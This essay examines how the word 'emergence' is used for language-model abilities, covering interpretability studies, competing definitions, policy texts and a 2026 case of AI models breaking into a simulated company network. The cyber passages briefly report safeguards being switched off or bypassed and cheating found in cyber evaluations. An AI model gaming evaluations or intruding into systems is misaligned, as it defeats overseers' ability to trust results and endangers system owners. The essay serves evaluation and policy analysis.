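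Krakauer and colleagues reject double descent as evidence of a change in how a network works inside, because it also occurs in linear and polynomial regression under the right conditions. Their argument is convincing, since a polynomial has no internal mechanism to reorganise.

Krakauer and colleagues are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on an image network. The network's loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again, and at the peak the statistical pattern of its weights changed from an exponential to a power law. Krakauer and colleagues call this an emergent capability, which seems generous by their own standard. The new pattern shows that the organisation of the weights changed, but their standard also requires a coarse-grained description that predicts what the network does.

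### Three questions to ask about a mechanism

Berti and colleagues turn the criterion into three questions:

1. Does a low-dimensional mechanism, meaning one that a few variables can describe, track the ability?
2. Does intervening on the mechanism change the behaviour?
3. Does the mechanism screen off the weights, so that someone could predict the behaviour without them?

They report that researchers have not yet put these questions to most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

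One candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer that researchers trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues consider the case unproven because a later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics". They also saw only weak evidence that the network used it to predict legal moves.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence for a different ability. The researchers tested Llama3-70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on patterns of three words. A prompt might read "cat moon cat, tree gold tree, lamp rice". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "lamp". In the other pattern, ABB, the third word repeats the second. The researchers chose the words at random so that the model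 could not rely on associations between them. The model got 95 per cent of the answers right.

Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads do the work:

- In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words in each completed group and mark the third word as an A or a B.
- In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
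- In the late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that plays that role in the unfinished group.

To test the first two steps, they recorded the heads' outputs on a second prompt and copied them into the model while it processed the first. In this example, the second prompt would be "moon cat cat, gold tree tree, rice lamp". It follows ABB, but each completed group ends in the same word as before, and the right answer is still "lamp". If the heads carry only words, copying their outputs should not change the answer. If they carry roles, the model should apply ABB to the first prompt and answer "rice".

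Each head's score was the amount by which copying its output shifted the model's preference. Suppose the model rates "lamp" at 12 and "rice" at 8, so "rice" is 4 behind. If copying a head's output changes these ratings to 9 and 11, "rice" is now 2 ahead and the head scores 6. Fairly few heads had high scores, and they were in the layers the hypothesis predicted. A similar test that swapped the words and kept the pattern identified the retrieval heads.

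The researchers then disabled heads, starting with those that scored highest. For each of the three groups, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to lower the probability as much.

Based on these results, the answer to the first two questions is yes for this task. A single variable, A or B, tracks the pattern, and interfering with the heads that carry it changes the model's answer. Berti and colleagues also found that a simple decoder could read the variable with more than 98 per cent accuracy, even for words it had not been trained on. But the copying and disabling experiments used only 20 prompts each, and the copying experiment included only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

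The answer to the third question is a partial yes. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict what the model will do after an intervention. On ordinary prompts, however, they would predict a right answer every time, so the mechanism does not explain the 5 per cent that the model gets wrong. Someone who had never looked inside the model could predict just as well by assuming that it will complete the pattern. Yang and colleagues also found traces of the particular words in the outputs of the first two groups of heads, and describe the mechanism as approximate.

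### Mechanisms that appear after the score has risen

Yang and colleagues found a mechanism in a finished model, but they could not show that the network had previously worked in some other way. According to Berti and colleagues, the same three steps occur in three families of models, ranging from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Four versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, lacked reliable symbol abstraction heads and did badly on the task. Berti and colleagues suggest that the mechanism appears only beyond some threshold of scale or training data.

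Size alone cannot explain the difference. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks with the design of the smallest GPT-2 on a similar task, and these networks did develop symbol abstraction heads. But the networks applied the pattern to the last group of words differently from the larger models, so the experiment reproduces only part of the mechanism.

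Li and Webb also followed the change during training. They averaged the network's activity at the third word over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, then used the difference between the two averages to try to switch the network from one pattern to the other on new prompts. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the network then gave the answer that the other pattern required. Because the averages cover many different words, this method should work only if the network represents the roles in much the same way whatever the words are.

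| Words in the vocabulary | Patterns in training | Flip rate when accuracy first reached 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

With 50 words, the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps as the network had needed to master the task. This strongly supports Krakauer and colleagues, because the network changed internally while its accuracy stayed near the maximum. However, a network with a low flip rate may still represent roles in a way that this intervention does not reach.

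A much smaller network, with two layers instead of twelve, took longer to learn the task with 50 words, but its flip rate was already 96 per cent when it did. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the larger network's first shortcut, which relied on statistics about particular words.

A test can still reveal such differences without examining the network's insides if two mechanisms would give different answers on it. In another experiment with a small vocabulary, each word appeared in only one role during training. The networks did almost perfectly on new prompts that kept these roles and failed on prompts that reversed them. Tests of this kind can provide good evidence of how a network works, though a single benchmark curve cannot settle the question.

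Li and Webb also trained a simpler network without attention heads, and its flip rate also reached 100 per cent. They do not know how this network represents the roles. The same coarse-grained description apparently fits two networks built from different parts, much as the same equations describe the flow of water and oil.

### Whether every trained network qualifies

On this view, a gradual change can be emergent and a sudden one may not be, so the word is less useful to people who worry about dangerous abilities appearing without warning. They cannot predict whether the next model's scores will jump just from knowing that a model has a neat internal mechanism.

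A more serious objection is that the criterion may be too broad. Rogers and Luccioni accept that emergence in the philosophers' sense applies to language models, but point out that it applies equally to a simple network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. CSET's broad sense of the word likewise covers every ability of a neural network. If the review classifier works by adding up points for good and bad words, that short description predicts its answers without listing the weights, so the classifier meets the minimum standard.

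Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, which is that all engineered systems must screen off irrelevant detail. They reply that people rarely call such systems emergent, because someone designed or trained them to behave as they do. But language models are all trained too, so this reply could rule out calling any of their abilities emergent. A better reply would be to require a change, so that the short description fits the network only after some point in training or above some size. Li and Webb's networks meet this requirement. The review classifier might meet it too, since its weights start out random. Anyone claiming emergence therefore also has to specify the earlier network and how much better the description must fit the later one.

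In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík defends the broad use of the term. He agrees that the shape of a curve cannot define emergence. He argues that if people had built only large models, they would have had no small ones to compare them with, but the abilities would still have needed an explanation. In his view, an ability is emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can deduce it from the behaviour of single neurons. He regards suddenness, unpredictability and the lack of explicit training as aspects of one phenomenon. But these features can occur separately, so nobody can infer which of them an ability has from the fact that it is emergent in his sense.

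Havlík also doubts that a mechanistic explanation is a satisfactory goal, because networks are too complicated and too sensitive to small changes. He cites experiments in which changing one starting weight by about a ten-billionth affected the outcome as much as choosing all new starting weights. This sensitivity makes it hard to predict which network a training run will produce, but it does not stop researchers from explaining a trained network, as Yang and colleagues partly did. Havlík could reply that they found the mechanism by experimenting on the whole model rather than deducing it from the neurons.

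The three views differ most clearly in what would count against a claim that an ability is emergent.

| View | A counterexample would be |
|---|---|
| Krakauer and colleagues | an ability for which no description simpler than the weights predicts what the network does, however suddenly it appeared |
| CSET's broad sense | an ability that engineers built in by hand |
| Havlík | an ability that someone deduced from the behaviour of single neurons, without running the network |

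Krakauer and colleagues would not call a network emergent if it stored the answers to all 810,000 three-digit sums separately. CSET would, because training produced the ability. Havlík would too, as long as the answers were spread across the network in a way that nobody could deduce from its neurons.

Progress in explaining networks also affects the views differently. Rogers and Luccioni say that the philosophers' sense fits language models because researchers cannot yet use the models' weights to explain what the models encode. A complete explanation of Llama's word patterns would remove that reason but strengthen the case for emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense.

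## Rewriting a claim so that it can be tested

Two people can agree about everything a network does and still disagree about whether its abilities are emergent. Their discussion will be more productive if they avoid the word and describe what they think happened in enough detail that someone could show they are wrong.

### A form for the claim

The table below lists what to write down. The last column gives the entries for the claim that GPT-3 suddenly became better at three-digit addition.

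| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Models | names and versions, with any tools, safeguards or help in the prompt | the eight GPT-3 models of 2020, with solved examples in the prompt |
| Axis and range | what grows from one model to the next, and between what limits | parameters, from 125 million to 175 billion |
| Task and scoring rule | the test, and what earns credit | three-digit addition, scored by exact match and by accuracy on each digit |
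| Test items | the number of questions | 2,000 |
| Training runs | the number of runs at each size | one |
| Forecast | who made it, when, from what information, and the permitted error | none on record |
| Training | what the developers aimed to teach, and what someone searched the data for | next-token prediction; a search for the test problems found 17 of them |
| Refuting result | a result that someone could actually obtain | a steady rise in accuracy per digit, once someone trains several models at each of several sizes in between |

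Most claims need only some of the rows. Someone who says that GPT-3's addition surprised them needs a forecast but no axis, and someone who says that nobody taught it to add needs only the rows on the models, the task and the training. The weak entries matter most because they rule out stronger claims. One training run per size is too few to locate the threshold exactly, and nobody can say that a forecast failed if none was recorded. The search also did not cover other sums.

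The evidence supports a plainer claim that doesn't depend on the definition of "emergence". In the 2020 GPT-3 series, accuracy on three-digit addition was below 1 per cent in every model with up to 6.7 billion parameters, about 8 per cent in the model with 13 billion and 80 per cent in the model with 175 billion.

The refuting result is the hardest row to fill in. If a smaller model succeeds, a defender of the claim "No smaller model can do this" can always object that the model had too much help. A better version of the claim limits the help beforehand, such as "no model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, trained on the same text, will get half the questions right after fine-tuning on up to 100 examples".

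### What the replacement words commit their user to

Critics of the term "emergence" have suggested several replacements. Each implies a claim of its own, and some of these claims are harder to support than a claim of emergence.

| Word | What its user claims | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | the model got the ability from training | scale, speed and surprise |
| Training dynamics | something changed in the course of a training run | how finished models of different sizes compare |
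| Generalisation | the model handles cases it did not train on | how different those cases are from its training |
| Breakthrough | in BIG-bench's sense, a score stays flat and then jumps; in ordinary use, the result is important | the cause of the jump, and whether anyone expected it |
| Phase transition | a system changes its organisation at a critical value of some quantity | whether the change is useful or was expected |

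"Learned" is the safest word for most abilities, but it can still be wrong. A chatbot that passes every sum to a calculator has not learned to add, although it may have learned when to use the calculator.

"Training dynamics" names a subject of study, so a writer cannot replace "emergent" with it without rewriting the sentence. The rewriting helps because the writer then has to make a checkable claim about what changed and when, for example that accuracy rose from 5 to 80 per cent between steps 20,000 and 25,000.

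A claim that a model generalises should specify how far the test problems differ from the training problems. The word "generalise" applies both to a model that trains on some two-digit sums and solves others, and to one that trains on sums of up to 35 digits and solves 40-digit sums, although the second achievement is greater.

"Phase transition" is the most demanding. As Krakauer and colleagues describe it in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, physicists identify a *control variable*, which they can change, and an *order parameter*, which measures how the system is organised and follows a power law close to the transition. For a magnet, the control variable is the temperature *T* and the order parameter is the magnetisation *m*. In the simplest theory, just below the critical temperature T_c,

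m = A√(T_c − T),

where *A* is a constant. The magnetisation is *A* at one degree below the critical temperature, 2*A* at four degrees below and 3*A* at nine, and it is zero at any temperature above.

Suppose someone says that a model's memorisation of biographies undergoes a phase transition as biographies take up more of the training text. The control variable is the biographies' share of the text, and the order parameter might be the fraction of facts the model remembers. The speaker would have to measure that fraction at many shares close to the threshold, fit a law to the measurements, and show that the network is organised differently on the two sides. The rise should also become steeper in larger networks, as physical transitions do in larger systems. A steep benchmark curve with five points would not establish any of this. Some transitions, such as boiling, involve a jump instead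 of a power law, so the speaker should say which kind they mean.

Krakauer and colleagues think that "learning", "inference", "compression" and perhaps "development" describe nearly everything that people call emergent in language models. "Compression" is also a substantial claim, because it requires showing that the network stores less information than it would need to record each case separately.

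### Dropping the word or defining it

The argument for dropping "emergence" is that the word often adds nothing. In her 2025 slides, Rogers gives an example of wishful thinking from a research paper, whose authors believe that "the emergence capabilities of LLMs hold promise" for a task in analysing texts about events. Without that word, the sentence would mean that language models may be useful for the task, which is all the authors had grounds to claim.

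The argument for keeping the word "emergence" is that one of its meanings has no good substitute. Engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics because a simpler description of steel and stone predicts what the bridge will do. Krakauer and colleagues value emergence because it lets a simpler description replace a detailed one. The word "learned" does not express this, since a network can learn a million answers one by one without a simpler description of it becoming possible.

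A compromise is to keep the word and define it. Rogers and Luccioni accept that nobody can impose a single definition on a whole field, so they ask authors to state their own. They do so for "large language model", which they reserve for models trained on at least a billion tokens, if the text is English. They admit that the figure is arbitrary, and it oddly makes tinyBERT, with only 4.4 million parameters, count as large because of the amount of text it was trained on. But because the definition is explicit, readers who disagree can identify exactly which part they dispute.

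Definitions work less well when readers already have another meaning in mind. CSET calls Wei and colleagues' formal definition incomplete because it leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, which most people consider central to the paper. CSET uses the example of professional basketball players, who have made many small improvements to gain abilities they lacked at age five. Those abilities would be emergent by the formal definition, but CSET points out that elsewhere in the paper Wei and colleagues treat such gradual improvement as an alternative to emergence.

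A claim is therefore best stated without the word "emergent". An author can still mention the word once elsewhere so that people searching for it will find the work. Researchers who study the internal workings of networks have a good reason to keep using it, provided that they define it and never use it for a steep curve or a surprise.

### What the confusion has cost

The US House Science Committee wrote that a claim about emergence had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". CSET takes this to be about Wei and colleagues' paper, although the committee may have had other work in mind. The analysis was a study by Schaeffer and colleagues, which tested whether steep rises remain under a different scoring rule. "Debunked" suggests that all the findings are false. If the committee did mean Wei and colleagues' paper, it inferred from a result about suddenness that larger models have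 no abilities that smaller ones lack and that nobody needs to worry about predicting such abilities, neither of which follows from a smoother curve.

Stanford HAI drew a different conclusion from the same study. Its 2023 article has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" and tells readers not to worry about stumbling on such a system, meaning one with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The article quotes Schaeffer as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

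Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abilities appear suddenly by rescoring existing results, but the conclusion in the article was that general intelligence could be predicted. To support that conclusion, somebody would have to choose a continuous metric for general intelligence in advance, which nobody had done, then measure it in today's models and extrapolate it correctly.

The article also opens with the claim that language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts". This claim is about how a network works as a whole, so rescoring the network's answers cannot test it. The article uses one study of scoring rules as evidence about three meanings of emergence, although the study is relevant to only one of them.

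A voiceover on *60 Minutes*, quoted by CSET, said that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". The example was the Google model that could translate Bengali. The demonstration showed that the model had the skill, but the programme also inferred that nobody had expected it and that the model had acquired it without being taught. Testing the first inference would require a forecast made beforehand, and testing the second would require examining the training data. CSET notes that no scientific definition of emergence had included the idea that models teach themselves.

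The phrase also misleads viewers about who is responsible. Viewers who are told that a system taught itself may conclude that its makers could have done nothing about it, while those who are told that it learned from text a company collected can ask what else was in that text.

### Two arguments about dangerous abilities

People who worry about emergence often treat two arguments as one. A 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in giant AI experiments warned of "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities" (quoted by Stanford HAI). The danger might be that an ability appears between one model and the next, or that a model already has an ability nobody has found. The two dangers call for different evidence and precautions.

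How likely an ability is to appear between two models depends on how steeply it rises and how far apart the models are. Suppose a developer regards 5 per cent success on a harmful task as a warning and 50 per cent as dangerous. The table below gives the chance that one model scores below 5 per cent and the next model tested scores above 50. It assumes that the rise is equally likely to start anywhere between the two models on a logarithmic axis.

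| Increase in compute that takes success from 5 to 50% | Each model uses twice the compute of the last | Each model uses ten times the compute of the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% | 82% |
| 4 times | 0% | 40% |
| 100 times | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, the rise is neither very steep nor very gradual, and the outcome depends entirely on the spacing. Developers can therefore reduce this risk by training models in smaller steps or testing copies saved during training, even if they don't know whether abilities appear suddenly. Showing that a rise is gradual also reduces the worry, but only if it is gradual compared with the developers' steps.

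Partial credit can also bring the warning forward, if someone has worked out what partial success at the harmful task looks like.

An ability can improve steadily over five generations of models and still be unknown because nobody tested for it, so the argument about an undiscovered ability does not depend on the shape of the curve. CSET gives the example of RAND Corporation trials in which teams planned biological attacks with or without the help of a language model. The models did not seem to help. But the trials came almost a year after the release of GPT-4, so for most of that year the public had no such evidence either way.

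CSET points out that an evaluation can show that a model has an ability but can seldom show that it lacks one. Before release, a tester may fail to get past a model's safeguards by hand when an automated search would succeed. Someone may also discover a better way of prompting after release, as happened when people began asking models to reason step by step.

To guard against undiscovered abilities, testers can run a wider range of tests, try harder to get the model's best performance on each one, and test again after release. The argument would be weaker if developers tested broadly before each release and outsiders then found few abilities that the tests had missed.

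### How policy texts put it

*Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung and colleagues (2023), an early and influential policy paper, said that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, a wording that covers both arguments. It defined frontier models as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities" and, as Rogers and Luccioni note, acknowledged that "sufficiently dangerous" was vague. It answered the objection that jumps come from the scoring rule in the same way as Wei, by saying that all-or-nothing measures are the ones that matter for real tasks. This is a fair reply about harm, because an attack that almost works may do no damage, but it does not show that the harm is unpredictable.

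Later official texts are more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the predictability of sudden leaps as an open question. The EU's AI Act (2024) avoids the question by setting a threshold that anyone with the figures can check. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times the estimate for Gopher. The threshold determines which companies have extra duties, and it would do this equally well if no ability changed abruptly at that point.

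The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models (2025) comes closest to separating the two arguments. It asks developers of the most capable models to run lighter tests at set points, which they may define by training compute, and this deals with the spacing of tests. It also asks for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, which deals with abilities that nobody has thought of. "Abilities that the planned tests do not cover" would be clearer there than "emergent properties".

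Company policies can also describe abilities without using the word "emergence". Under its safety framework, OpenAI rates a model's cybersecurity ability as Critical if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. This definition describes what the model can do without specifying how or when it became able to do it. It would be easier to test if OpenAI specified how many systems count as "many".

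### A current case: the simulated network

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, the hardest of its simulated company networks. Zero Energy has stronger security than an earlier network and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault.

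AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show how the public versions would behave. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the successful models more initial access than AISI intended.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). "Step change" could mean a large improvement, a sudden one or an unexpected one.

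**Suddenness.** The difference between the models is too large to be due to chance in the testing. A model that succeeds in 11 runs out of 11 has a true success rate of at least 76 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But a complete break-in counts as a success only if the model completes every step in a long series. In a 30-step attack, raising the success rate on each step from 90 to 99 per cent raises the overall rate from 4 to 74 per cent.

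AISI's results on the earlier network show how much the choice of measure can matter. That attack had 32 steps. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 attempts out of 10, and that it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never completed the attack but averaged 16 steps. The ability appears suddenly if only completed attacks are counted, but the average progress of the best model rose from half of the steps to about two-thirds. Counting steps has its own weakness, because the later steps may be harder than the earlier ones.

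The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on other tasks. The table below gives success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

These are big gains, but in every row where GPT-6 Astra succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes succeeded too. The older model also did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, so either the labels are a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model, or the differences between those three scores are partly due to chance. Zero Energy was probably in a range of difficulty where the older model almost always failed and the newer one almost always succeeded. The gap might have been smaller on an easier network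 and absent on a much harder one.

As with ARC-AGI-3, none of these results shows how the ability changes with scale, because the models may differ in more than size. The amount of computing a model is allowed to use during the test also affects the results. In a summary of its work on this problem, AISI says raising that limit changes both the measured ability and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

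*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". This is useful evidence of surprise because AISI built the test. A prediction with a date and a probability would be better evidence.

AISI had also published a trend in the length of the security tasks that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded the February trend as well. Over eight months, the length would double under the first estimate and grow to about 3.3 times its starting value under the second, so anyone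 who calls the December result unpredictable has to specify which forecast it defied. Neither estimate directly predicts when a model would break into a particular network.

OpenAI was less surprised. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it said that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. This warned outsiders, but it was not a forecast from smaller models, because OpenAI based it on preliminary tests of Astra itself.

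**Training.** The break-ins alone don't show where the ability came from. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view, about an earlier model, that such abilities increasingly come as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, and less from training aimed at them. This is the weak form of "not trained for", and it may or may not hold for Astra. The strong form is hardly plausible, since the web is full of writing about computer security. Because no weakness was planted, it is less likely that the models had seen this exact puzzle before, but they could still have learned about similar weaknesses.

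The table below shows what further data each claim would need.

| Claim about GPT-6 Astra | Data still needed |
|---|---|
| The ability appeared suddenly | the share of the attack that each model completed; models between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tested with the same access and the same limit on computing |
| The ability appeared suddenly with scale | several sizes of one model, trained in the same way, with more than one run at each size |
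| Nobody could have predicted it | forecasts with dates and probabilities, including any that OpenAI made from smaller models |
| Nobody trained it for this | OpenAI's records of the security tasks used in training; tests of the model before and after each training stage |
| It can do this reliably | new runs with the setup error corrected, and a check of the records for cheating |

The last check is a reasonable precaution, because in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

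A full statement of the case would then read as follows:

With cyber safeguards off and no active defenders, GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A run counted as a success only if the model broke in completely. A setup error gave the successful models extra initial access. AISI had expected the network to resist for longer but published no probability for this. The comparison does not isolate the effect of scale, and nobody has published a check of the training data for this ability. The claim that GPT-6 Astra can break in reliably will be false if the model succeeds in fewer than 10 of 20 new runs with the setup error corrected.
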